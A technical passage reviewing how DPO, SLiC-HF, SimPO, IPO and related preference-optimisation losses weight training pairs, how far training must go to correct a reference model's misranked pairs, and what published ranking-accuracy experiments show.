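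The original hinge does prioritize likelihood-misranked pairs. The example pair starts at $s=-20$ with full weight and keeps it until the order has reversed, while a pair that starts with a lead of 20 gets none. Mohri and Zhong, Tang and colleagues, and Hugging Face all associate the reference-adjusted hinge with SLiC, but it can weight the same pair differently from the original. After the example pair has gained 12 units, the original hinge still gives it full weight, while Hugging Face's version, at $\beta=0.1$, gives it none.

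With raw log-probabilities, the hinge also pushes at full strength on preferred responses that are misranked only because they are long. Meng and colleagues warn that this forces a model to inflate the probability of long sequences. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained directly on human-labelled pairs written by other models. The summaries kept getting longer without settling at a stable length, and they suspected that the unfamiliar source of the responses was the cause. Training on ranked samples from the model itself did converge, but summary length still rose from 24 words to about 38. Some of the growth may reflect what raters like, so the evidence against the raw hinge is suggestive at most.

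SimPO avoids the problem by averaging over tokens. Write $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the policy's average log-probability per token on the two responses. Its loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big)$, where $\gamma>0$ is a target margin, and the pair weight is

$$\sigma\big(\gamma-\beta(a_w-a_l)\big)$$

SimPO's weight, like DPO's, lies strictly between 0 and 1. It is higher for pairs the model misranks by length-normalised likelihood. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5.

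With $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ and the example pair's lengths of 60 and 40 tokens, the averages are −2.0 and −2.5, the SimPO margin is 1.0, and the weight is 0.50. Swapping the averages would raise the initial weight to 0.88, so SimPO does distinguish between pairs at the first step. However, the example pair counts as correctly ranked under SimPO and as misranked under the original SLiC-HF hinge.

The target margin $\gamma$ shifts the weight curve to the right, which narrows the gap in weight between misranked and correctly ranked pairs. Without it, a pair at a SimPO margin of −2 has 7.4 times the weight of a pair at 2, but with $\gamma=1.5$ it has only 2.6 times the weight. Liu and colleagues see this as reducing the emphasis on misranked pairs, and Deng and colleagues object to the extra weight on pairs that are already ranked correctly. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, the model's answers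 improved as $\gamma$ grew and then got worse.

### Training without the weight

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline without the weight, called unlikelihood training. It maximises the log-probability of the preferred response and minimises that of the rejected one, with an optional coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on the second part. At $\alpha=1$ the loss on a pair is $-s$, and its gradient is the bracket from the DPO gradient multiplied by the same constant at every margin.

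The baseline worked well enough on a sentiment task with movie reviews to include in the comparison. When summarising Reddit posts, however, the model produced a word or two that made sense and then repeated "when". The researchers left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue results and attributed the failure to minimising likelihood without a constraint. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling as the rejected response becomes less probable. Under DPO, the same drop in the rejected response's probability would widen the margin and reduce the pair's weight.

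Rafailov and colleagues take the failure as a sign that the weighting is important. It is good evidence that a pair's weight has to fall once the pair is ranked correctly, but little evidence on whether misranked pairs need more weight than others, because the baseline removed both features at once. The hinge loss keeps only the first feature. It gives the same weight to all pairs below its target and none to pairs that have reached it. With that loss, Zhao and colleagues trained summarisation models whose outputs an automatic judge preferred to human-written summaries 82 to 86% of the time. Their imitation term may have helped to keep the text coherent, but Tang and colleagues used a hinge loss without such a term and still found that it performed about as well as the logistic loss.

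### What the weight leaves out

The pair weight is only one factor in the gradient. It multiplies the difference between two log-probability gradients, which varies greatly in size from pair to pair.

A pair's weight doesn't fully determine its effect on training, partly because responses differ in length. The gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses tend to have larger gradients. Meng and colleagues note that long sequences can dominate DPO training for this reason; SimPO divides each response's gradient by its length. Suppose one pair has a weight of 0.88 and another has a weight of 0.12 but responses ten times as long. If the token gradients all pointed the same way, the longer pair would have the larger weighted gradient, 1.2 against 0.88. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the extra length would only about triple the longer pair's gradient,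 and the shorter pair's would be larger, 0.88 against about 0.4. Real gradients presumably fall somewhere in between.

The size of a pair's gradient also depends on how probable its tokens are. A language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. When a token has probability $p$, the slope of its log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$. The slope is 0.86 for a token with a log-probability of −2 and 0.10 for one with a log-probability of −0.1. Improbable tokens therefore tend to produce larger gradients, although the effect on the model's parameters also depends on the rest of the network. Two pairs with the same starting weight of 0.50 can thus produce gradients of considerably different sizes. This also helps explain the damage done by unlikelihood training, where the gradient on a rejected response does not fade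 as the response becomes improbable.

The optimiser then rescales the total gradient. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, and Hugging Face's library defaults to AdamW, a variant of Adam. Both divide each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so halving every pair's weight from the start would hardly change the steps. A pair's influence therefore depends on its share of the total gradient, which can grow far more than the ceiling on its weight would suggest.

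In a batch of 64 pairs whose log-probability gradients are equally large, each pair supplies 1.6% of the total weight at the first step. Suppose that later 60 of them have a DPO margin of 4 and the other four have a margin of −2. Each of those four has risen in weight only from 0.50 to 0.88, but together they now supply 77% of the total. The optimiser partly compensates for the smaller overall gradient by taking relatively larger steps, with a delay because its estimate of gradient size averages over many past batches. Under DPO, a few reward-misranked pairs can therefore come to dominate the updates late in training, and if their labels are wrong, most of the total weight pushes the model in the wrong direction.

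## How far training must go to reverse a wrong order

A likelihood-misranked pair flips once the policy has closed the whole reference gap $c$. At that point $s=0$, so the margin $m=\beta(s+c)$ equals $\beta c$, which also determines the loss.

### The flip threshold

Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly by likelihood if and only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most

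$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

The order is correct when $s\ge 0$, counting a tie as correct. Adding $c$ to both sides and multiplying by $\beta>0$ gives the equivalent condition $m\ge\beta c$. The loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ falls as $m$ rises, so the margin is at least $\beta c$ exactly when the loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

For the example pair, with $c=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, the margin must reach 2. At that point, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127 and the pair weight from 0.50 to 0.12. The table repeats the calculation for a larger gap and a smaller $\beta$.

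| Reference gap $c$ | $\beta$ | Margin at the flip | Loss at the flip | Pair weight at the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |

Yang and colleagues found that the reference gap had a standard deviation of about 47 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback, so a gap of 50 is not unusual.

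The threshold also applies to pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. With $c=-20$ and $\beta=0.1$, the threshold is 2.127, so the pair stays correctly ranked even if training on other pairs triples its initial loss. At a loss of 0.5, the trained model therefore ranks the example pair incorrectly but ranks a pair that started with a lead of 20 correctly.

An average loss is even less informative. Among pairs with a gap of at most 20, again at $\beta=0.1$, each one that is still misranked has a loss above 0.127, so the misranked share is below the average loss divided by 0.127. To guarantee that at most a tenth remain misranked, the average loss would have to be 0.0127 or less. An average above 0.127 doesn't guarantee that any of the pairs are ranked correctly.

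IPO's squared loss is zero when the log-odds have risen by a fixed target of $1/(2\tau)$. Chen and colleagues show that the pair is still in the wrong order at that point if its reference gap is larger than the target. A perfect fit leaves the example pair at $s=-10$ with a target of 10 and at $s=10$ with a target of 30. They suggest that adjusting the target to each pair's reference gap could solve the problem.

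### The ideal optimum

Whether a perfectly trained policy would reverse a pair depends on how many raters agree with the label. Let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who prefer $y_w$. Averaged over many raters, the loss on the pair is

$$-\alpha\log\sigma(m)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its slope in $m$ is $\sigma(m)-\alpha$, so the minimum is at $\sigma(m)=\alpha$, or $m=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. Dividing by $\beta$ and subtracting $c$ gives the policy's log-odds. Written as a ratio of probabilities, this is the formula that Chen and colleagues derive for both DPO and RLHF:

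$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The ratio exceeds 1 only if $\alpha>\sigma(\beta c)$, which for the example pair means that more than 88% of raters must prefer $y_w$. If 80% prefer it, the ideal optimum is at $s=-20+13.9=-6.1$, where the rejected response is still about 460 times as probable as the preferred one. Training the policy further, until the order flips, would raise the expected loss from 0.500 to 0.527.

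With a gap of 50, more than 99.3% of raters would have to agree. At $\beta=0.01$, the required share falls to 55% for a gap of 20 and 62% for a gap of 50. In each case, this share equals one minus the pair's weight at the point where its order flips.

The *ideal ranking accuracy* of a dataset is the share of its pairs that the ideal optimum orders correctly:

$$\mathcal{R}^*=\Pr\big[\alpha>\sigma(\beta c)\big]$$

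Chen and colleagues estimated idealized ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs a model would rank correctly if it optimized the preference loss perfectly. They tested four models on the AlpacaFarm validation set, which has four human votes per pair. With raw probabilities, the median estimates across values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10 were 93–99%, while the models' actual accuracies were 40–42%.

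That shortfall is probably too large. The formula is undefined at $\alpha=1$, so the paper replaced a unanimous vote with odds of roughly 999 to 1, enough at $\beta=0.1$ to overcome a gap of 69. Four votes are weak evidence for such odds. If the true share behind a 4–0 vote were 90%, the optimum could overcome a gap of only 22. The paper's lowest estimate of ideal accuracy, 90% for Zephyr, is also hard to reconcile with the formula. At $\beta=10$, even odds of 999 to 1 shift the log-odds by only 0.69, so the ideal accuracy should be close to the reference model's 41.5%. It could reach 90% only if almost half of all pairs had a gap between 0 and 0.69, which is implausible for log-probabilities summed over whole responses.

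### One label treated as certain

Most datasets have one label per pair, so the loss for each pair contains only that label's term and has no finite optimum. As training lowers the loss, the margin eventually passes $\beta c$, however large the gap is. A model that is flexible enough and trained for long enough would order every pair as labelled, including the mislabelled ones.

Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a preference that all raters share, which has an optimum at infinity, with a single rater's report, which is one draw from an unknown $\alpha$. The same distinction appears in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), which treats each rater's ranking as a ballot. The DPO objective then counts votes in both directions, and a change of variables turns it into the ordinary Bradley–Terry likelihood. For two responses, that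 likelihood has a finite maximum only if each has won at least one vote.

At $\beta=0.1$ and with 80% agreement, DPO's optimum leaves the example pair misranked if the data reflect all the raters, but corrects the order if the data contain only a single label, favoring $y_w$. Real training falls between these cases because similar pairs can have opposite labels and developers stop training early.

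### Does DPO need a good reference model to match RLHF?

Yang and colleagues see the threshold as a hidden flaw in DPO's derivation. Let $\Delta r$ be the true reward difference. RLHF's optimal policy has $s^*=-c+\Delta r/\beta$, so it prefers $y_w$ only if $c<\Delta r/\beta$. They call this DPO's implicit assumption and state as a theorem that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if it holds for every pair. Where it fails, they argue, DPO rewards improvement over the reference model and not the correct order. Training can then end in what they call the *undesirable solution space*:

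$$-c<s<0$$

Here the margin is positive but the likelihood order is still wrong, as it is for the example pair at $s=-8$. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this problem "premature satisfaction", because DPO's learning signal weakens once the policy has improved on the reference model, even if the policy still assigns a higher likelihood to the rejected response.

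The region exists, but the theorem is wrong about what it means for equivalence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\Delta r=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, and substituting this makes RLHF's optimum identical to DPO's ideal optimum. The algebra holds whatever the sign of $s^*$, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. If 80% of raters prefer $y_w$, both methods have their optimum at $s=-6.1$ and leave the example pair misranked. Mohri and Zhong prove a more general version of the equivalence, which covers penalties other than the KL divergence and requires no condition on the quality of the reference model.

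Yang and colleagues' argument that DPO and RLHF diverge mishandles the labels. They start from RLHF's optimum, slightly raise the odds of $y_w$ on one wrongly ordered pair, and find that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the labels that favour $y_w$. With the other 20% included, the same change raises the loss. If every label did favour $y_w$, the change would lower the loss on any pair, however good the reference model, so the argument would prove that DPO and RLHF never agree. It actually compares a label treated as certain with a preference that raters only partly share. In that comparison, DPO orders the pair better because it keeps raising the odds of $y_w$ after RLHF has stopped.

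At the first step of DPO training, the margin is zero and the pair weight is one half, whatever $c$ is. This counts against a second claim, that DPO's gradient is small when the reference model is badly wrong. The weight shrinks as the pair gets closer to flipping into the right order, but it shrinks just as fast for a correctly ranked pair whose log-odds improve by the same amount. With single labels, the policy may move slowly through the undesirable region, but the loss has no minimum there where the policy could get stuck.

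In another appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF also ends up preferring the rejected response in these cases. They still distinguish it from DPO because RLHF's trade-off is explicit. Its optimum balances reward against the KL penalty, and developers who dislike the result can lower $\beta$ or improve the reward model. They argue that developers can't see DPO's failure in the loss curve. This is a fair practical point, since the example pair's loss falls from 0.693 to 0.26 while its order stays wrong. But developers can also adjust $\beta$ in DPO, and they can detect the problem by logging ranking accuracy.

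When measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$, the condition failed on 45.5% of pairs. The average of $\Delta r/\beta$ was 0.20, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference that small means raters split 50.5 to 49.5. The reward scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the 45.5% is essentially the share of pairs that the reference model misranks. A realistic scale would lower that percentage, though not by much. If the gaps were normally distributed and 75% of raters agreed with each label, the condition would still fail on about 37% of pairs.

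### Adding a constraint

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective, $\gamma$ times the average of $s$ over the dataset, which favours policies that order the pairs as labelled. The loss they derive from it, Constrained Preference Optimization, subtracts an amount $g$ from the DPO margin:

$$-\log\sigma(m-g),\qquad g=\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

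This raises the pair weight at the flip from $\sigma(-\beta c)$ to $\sigma(g-\beta c)$. The formula as written is unusable for long text. The example pair's preferred response has probability $e^{-120}$, so with the paper's setting of $\gamma=0.25$, $g$ is about $3\times10^{51}$. The weight would be 1 at every step, as in Rafailov and colleagues' unlikelihood baseline. The experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities or a constant margin.

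A stricter version requires $s\ge\gamma$ on every pair. Its loss is easier to interpret. For a pair that the reference model misranks, it is approximately

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s-\gamma)\big)$$

The reference gap has cancelled out. This version works almost like a loss without a reference model on misranked pairs and like DPO on pairs with a large lead. Yang and colleagues list testing it as future work.

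The first version did better than DPO on both benchmarks. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO, and its Arena-Hard score was 32.6%, against 28.9%. Another test used a variant of DPO with the reference gap set to zero on every misranked pair, so the loss on those pairs only has to fall to 0.693. With a newer judge model, this variant scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, and the constrained loss scored 34.0%. Removing the reference model's wrong preferences therefore does not seem to account for the gain. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since 0.25 was the best of seven values of $\gamma$ on that benchmark, and the score at 0.10 was 26.5%.

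A further test used a worse reference model, made by fine-tuning the original on rejected responses. This raised the share of pairs it misranked to 53–60%. DPO then scored 15–17% and the constrained loss 24–28%. Both runs also started from this worse model, so the test doesn't separate the effect of a bad reference from that of a bad starting point.

### When a near-optimal loss leaves the order wrong

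Mohri and Zhong also reach a pessimistic conclusion, but without relying on a reference gap. They rank responses by a score, which for DPO is the implicit reward. Their theorem concerns classes of models in which, for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a pair of responses whose scores are within $\varepsilon$ of each other under every model in the class. This condition is meant to cover near-synonyms.

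The proof uses a dataset of one such pair, whose label is certain. A model that scores all responses equally gets this pair wrong under the paper's convention for ties, so its ranking error is 100%. With $\beta=1$, its loss is $\log 2$. The best model in the class has a score difference of at most $\varepsilon$, so its loss is at least $\log(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two losses differ by less than 0.005. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this difference approaches zero, but the equal-scoring model's ranking error stays at 100%.

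This is consistent with the bound by Wills and colleagues, under which a loss within 0.005 of the minimum keeps reward accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best achievable, because the two results define the minimum differently. Wills and colleagues compare with the best of all possible predictors, whose loss is zero when the label is certain, so the tied model's loss is 0.693 above the minimum. Mohri and Zhong compare with the best model in a class that can barely tell the responses apart.

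The theorem thus shows that a loss close to the best a model class can achieve does not guarantee a correct order. It does not show that a low loss is compatible with a wrong reward order, although the paper's abstract claims that minimising the loss "to zero" can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. A pair with a DPO loss below $\log 2$ has a positive margin, so an average loss near zero leaves few pairs reward-misranked. In DPO, the tied model is the untrained policy, whose margins are all zero.

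It is also doubtful that large language models satisfy the premise. If a model scores two responses differently and the model class allows scores to be scaled up, the difference can grow without limit, so no bound of $\varepsilon$ can hold. Mohri and Zhong use this scaling later in the paper to prove that driving the DPO loss to zero on a finite dataset with consistent labels yields the correct order. The negative result is more relevant to models with bounded outputs or to training that stops early.

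The paper also reports training models on 100 pairs of near-identical responses. Standard DPO "stalled" at a loss of 0.17 and a margin of about 1.7. A margin of 1.7 means the model had learned to separate the responses in the labelled direction, although the construction assumes it cannot. The paper's own method, which requires a larger margin for pairs that differ more in meaning, reached a loss of 0.003. For near-synonyms, the required margin is close to zero and the method's loss function is almost the same as DPO's, so the improvement probably came from something else, such as the training settings.

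### Moving the threshold

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference term in the DPO loss as a constant offset for each example. The offset is $\beta c$, so developers can reduce it by changing $\beta$ or $c$, or by removing the reference model. The table applies each option to the example pair. In the third row, the reference model is replaced when the policy reaches $s=-8$.

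| Loss | Margin at the start | Margin at the flip | Loss at the flip | Pair weight, start to flip | Raters who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 0 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.50 to 0.12 | 88% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.01$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.50 to 0.45 | 55% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$, refreshed reference | 0 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.50 to 0.31 | 69% |
| No reference model, $\beta=0.1$ | −2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.88 to 0.50 | 50% |

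A smaller $\beta$ lowers the threshold, but the log-odds must still rise by 20. The misranked pair keeps most of its weight as this happens, but so do pairs that are already ranked correctly, so misranked pairs gain no priority. A smaller $\beta$ also moves the ideal optimum much further from the reference model. With 80% agreement, the optimum shifts the log-odds by 139 at $\beta=0.01$, compared with 14 at $\beta=0.1$.

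Refreshing the reference model makes the current policy the new starting point. When the policy at $s=-8$ becomes the reference, the reference's gap shrinks from 20 to 8, the margin drops from 1.2 to zero, and the pair weight rises from 0.23 to 0.50. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduced this method as TR-DPO (trust region DPO). According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), TR-DPO either replaces the reference model periodically or gradually blends the policy's parameters into it. Pan and colleagues' Pre-DPO also resets the policy, which then has to cover the full 20 units again, although the order flips at a margin of 0.8, the same as after a refresh without the reset.

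If each stage reached its ideal optimum, refreshing the reference model would be equivalent to lowering $\beta$. Every stage would multiply the odds by the same factor, so $k$ stages at $\beta$ would end where a single stage at $\beta/k$ would. With 80% agreement, the example pair's log-odds would be −6.1 after one stage and 7.7 after two. With 60% agreement, reversing the order would take five stages. Given enough stages, any majority would reverse a wrong order, however strongly the original reference model favored it.

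*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* reports that lowering $\beta$ alone did not match the results of updating the reference, which gave better scores at a greater distance from the supervised model. Both approaches have the same ideal endpoint, so the advantage presumably comes from the path training takes to reach it. Updating the reference may help by renewing the weight on half-corrected pairs, although it also resets the weight of pairs that no longer need it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites another method, M-DPO, for which a changing reference also beat a fixed one.

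*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that a fixed reference can limit performance, because the objective penalises departures from the model that training is meant to improve. If the reference is removed, a bare majority of raters is enough to reverse a wrong order. The objective then corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which replaces RLHF's reward for closeness to a reference with a reward for randomness in the policy.

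The drawback is that the loss no longer depends on what the model had already learned. With 80% agreement and $\beta=0.1$, the ideal log-odds are 13.9 for every pair, so a pair that started with a correct lead of 50 would lose most of it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* also cites evidence that policies without the anchor are prone to degenerate by assigning extreme probabilities. An intermediate option, which Chen and colleagues used in one experiment, is to multiply $c$ by a constant between 0 and 1. This scales the margin at which the order flips by the same factor.

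## Whether misranked pairs get corrected in practice

DPO must close the whole reference gap to correct a misranked pair, and developers often train for only one epoch (one pass over the data). Chen and colleagues raised the question of how many pairs are corrected in that time. In the run they describe in most detail, fewer than one in ten of the initially misranked pairs had flipped to the correct order when the model performed best on held-out data.

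### The flip experiment

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each model. They first fine-tuned each model and used the result as the reference. They then ran DPO for five epochs on GPT-2 and Pythia, but only one on Llama 2 because it needed more compute. They tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10 for the two smaller models and fixed it at 0.1 for Llama 2.

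They tracked 1,000 randomly chosen training pairs, comparing each pair's likelihood order under the reference model with its order under the policy as training went on. The pairs fall into four groups: those that stay correctly ranked, those that stay misranked, those that training corrects, and those that start correctly ranked and become misranked.

In the Pythia run, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs at the step with the lowest validation loss. The loss on the pairs that stayed misranked had still fallen and their reward margins had grown, as happens with the example pair when its margin rises to 1.2. Such pairs count as correct for reward accuracy, the measure that Wills and colleagues study.

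The 10% figure comes from one seed of one model. Chen and colleagues plot the size of each group over time for all nine runs but give no percentages. They say the main results hold for all three models. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, most of the pairs each model ranked correctly were ones its reference model had already ranked correctly.

So few flips can't change ranking accuracy much. Before any fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B ranks 46.6% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly, and Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on preferred responses changes ranking accuracy little. If the reference model in the experiment started at about the same level, it misranked about 53% of the pairs. Correcting a tenth of those would add about 5 points to the accuracy, minus any losses on pairs the model had ranked correctly.

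### Flips after overfitting

DPO does correct misranked pairs with more training. Chen and colleagues report that ranking accuracy on the training pairs rises substantially, but only long after the validation loss has started to climb. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs had their lowest validation loss at the end of the first epoch, so the later epochs were overfitting. A developer who watches the validation loss would have stopped training before this improvement.

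In a more extreme case, *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 HH-RLHF pairs for up to 1,000 epochs.

| Epoch | Average log-probability, preferred | Average log-probability, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The average log-odds of the preferred response rose by 117. The reference gaps that Yang and colleagues measured, on a different model and dataset, had a standard deviation of about 47, so most of the initially misranked pairs have probably flipped. This isn't certain, because a few pairs with huge gains could account for much of the rise. The log-probability of the preferred responses also fell, by 61 on average. The log-odds rose only because the log-probability of the rejected responses fell almost three times as far.

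The result for normal training is less certain than the title *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* suggests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all their flip runs used one dataset. Its labels are noisy, so the model may have ranked some of the pairs that did not flip correctly from the start. The responses came from Anthropic's models, not from the policies in the experiment. Of the three models tested, GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the other two from 2023. Chen and colleagues expect the finding to carry over to other datasets because the flip threshold applies to any pair. But the threshold determines only how far a pair has to move to flip, and experiments are needed to show how far ordinary training moves it.

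### Accuracies of released models

Chen and colleagues also measured the ranking accuracy of preference-tuned models released by other groups. The table shows each model's accuracy on AlpacaFarm's human-labelled validation pairs, next to the median estimate of its ideal ranking accuracy.

| Model | Raw accuracy | Ideal | Length-normalised accuracy | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
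| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The shortfall, which they call the "alignment gap", ranges from 19 to 59 points. The 19-point gap is for Gemma's length-normalised score, and every other gap is at least 44 points. The ideal values are probably too high, for the reasons given in the previous section. They are also calculated as if each model had optimised its loss on these same pairs. Zephyr and Tulu 2 were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, so part of their shortfall is a failure to generalise from one dataset to another. That part would exist even if DPO had corrected every misranked training pair.

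A comparison of the same model before and after DPO tells us more. Chen and colleagues scored the supervised versions of Zephyr and Tulu 2 as well, on samples of up to 1,000 pairs from each dataset. These are the raw accuracies:

| Test pairs | Zephyr, before and after DPO | Tulu 2, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test split) | 46.2% → 46.5% | 46.7% → 46.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test split) | 23.5% → 23.4% | 23.4% → 23.4% |
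| AlpacaFarm | 41.5% → 42.1% | 41.9% → 42.1% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 78.9% → 79.6% | 77.8% → 77.7% |

DPO barely changed the accuracies. The largest change was 0.7 points, which is small enough to be noise. With length-normalised probabilities, the largest change was 1.4 points, an increase in one case and a decrease in another.

Chen and colleagues scored UltraFeedback, the source of the DPO data for both models, differently from the other datasets. They counted a prompt as correct only if the model put all four responses in the right order. Zephyr went from 1.5% to 1.8% and Tulu 2 from 1.3% to 1.6%, while a random order would score 4.2%. Because a mistake in any of the six pairs makes the whole prompt count as wrong, DPO could have corrected many pairs with hardly any effect on the score.

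### Accuracy and the share of wrong pairs corrected

Even for ordinary pairs, accuracy doesn't reveal how many wrong orders training has corrected. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the ranking accuracy on the same pairs before and after training, $q$ the share of initially wrong pairs that training corrects, and $u$ the share of initially right pairs that it turns wrong. Then

$$A_1=A_0\,(1-u)+(1-A_0)\,q$$

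Two accuracies are not enough to determine $q$ and $u$. Zephyr's accuracy on AlpacaFarm rose from 41.5% to 42.1%. If it lost none of the pairs it had right, it corrected 1% of the pairs it had wrong. If it lost 10% of them, it corrected 8%. At the extreme, it lost every pair it had right and corrected 72% of the rest. That last case is very unlikely, but 1% and 8% are both plausible.

Final accuracy alone is even less informative, because it doesn't show how much the model improved during training. Zephyr reaches 79.6% on the Synthetic Instruct pairs after preference training, but it started at 78.9%. Untuned GPT-2 scores 65.9% on the same data.

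Other summary measures of ranking have the same problem. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), every method that trains on ranked responses raised the Spearman correlation between the model's ordering and the target ordering above the unaligned model's. This is a net improvement, unlike the flat accuracies of Zephyr and Tulu 2, but it is still a net figure, in which corrected pairs offset newly misranked ones.

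### Later accuracies for DPO and SimPO

Deng and colleagues (2025) reported much higher accuracies for the DPO and SimPO models they trained as baselines for their own method. They used four starting models. For the two "Base" models, they fine-tuned the pretrained weights and then trained on UltraFeedback pairs, whose responses other models had written. Each of the two "Instruct" models wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst.

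| Starting model | DPO, UltraFeedback | SimPO, UltraFeedback | DPO, RM-Bench hard | SimPO, RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 69.7% | 78.0% | 18.7% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 64.7% | 78.1% | 15.0% | 23.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 82.2% | 81.4% | 12.9% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79.2% | 84.5% | 15.1% | 22.4% |

The UltraFeedback columns are for the in-distribution test, which uses prompts from the training set. The accuracies are 65 to 84%, far above the 40–42% that Chen and colleagues found on AlpacaFarm. But we can't tell how many misranked pairs the newer models corrected during training, because Deng and colleagues give no accuracies for the starting models on these pairs. The Instruct models may well have ranked most of the pairs correctly before DPO.

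Deng and colleagues treat the raw and length-normalised orders as equivalent, so it is also unclear what their numbers measure. Their RM-Bench results suggest that they did not use raw probabilities there. This benchmark pairs a good answer with a subtly worse one and varies the style of both, from short plain text to long formatted text. The better answer has the more elaborate style on easy pairs, and the worse answer does on hard pairs. Raw log-probabilities fall sharply as answers get longer, so they should rank the long answer last nearly every time, giving a low score on the easy pairs and a high one on the hard pairs. The DPO models did the reverse, scoring 90–92% on the easy pairs and 13–19% on the hard ones. Length-normalised probabilities or implicit rewards could produce that pattern.

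Measurements of the raw order on UltraFeedback support the same conclusion. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* reports the share of held-out pairs whose preferred response has the higher raw probability. Its DPO model ended at 55.9%, compared with 64.7% for the one in the table, though both started from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The gap is much larger for SimPO. A SimPO-trained Llama 3 8B still had the wrong raw order on about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs, so its accuracy was about 55%, compared with 78% in the table. Length normalisation could explain this 23-point gap, because preferred responses tend to be longer. The test pairs also differed, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

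If so, the right comparison is with Chen and colleagues' length-normalised 53–54%, not their raw 40–42%. Even that comparison mixes human labels on one dataset with AI labels on another.

The test doesn't isolate how much training on their own responses contributed to the Instruct models' higher DPO scores, because those models also started from different weights. The models also do not seem to have been ranking their own text in the test, since Deng and colleagues describe the test responses as coming from a fixed set of response models.

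Deng and colleagues found that all eight baseline models scored higher on unseen prompts than on training prompts, with DPO at 76–87% and SimPO at 91–96%. But for the unseen prompts, they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Such pairs are easier to tell apart, so the higher accuracy is weak evidence of generalisation.

The clearest failure in these results is on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the DPO models preferred the worse answer in 81–87% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When both answers had the same style, the models chose the better one 55–59% of the time. Their ordering evidently depends far more on style than on which answer is better. SimPO does slightly better on the hard pairs and slightly worse on the easy ones. Without scores for the starting models, it is unclear whether DPO created this preference for style or failed to remove it.

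### Following the same pairs through training

Several more recent studies also follow particular pairs or groups of pairs, as Chen and colleagues did, but they record changes in log-probability or in the margin instead of counting how many likelihood orders flip. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* comes closest to such a count. It tracks the average log-odds, during training, of the held-out pairs that the reference model misranked. The average rose under DPO, but that could happen with many flips or none. If every pair went from −20 to −8, the average would rise by 12 and every pair would still be misranked.

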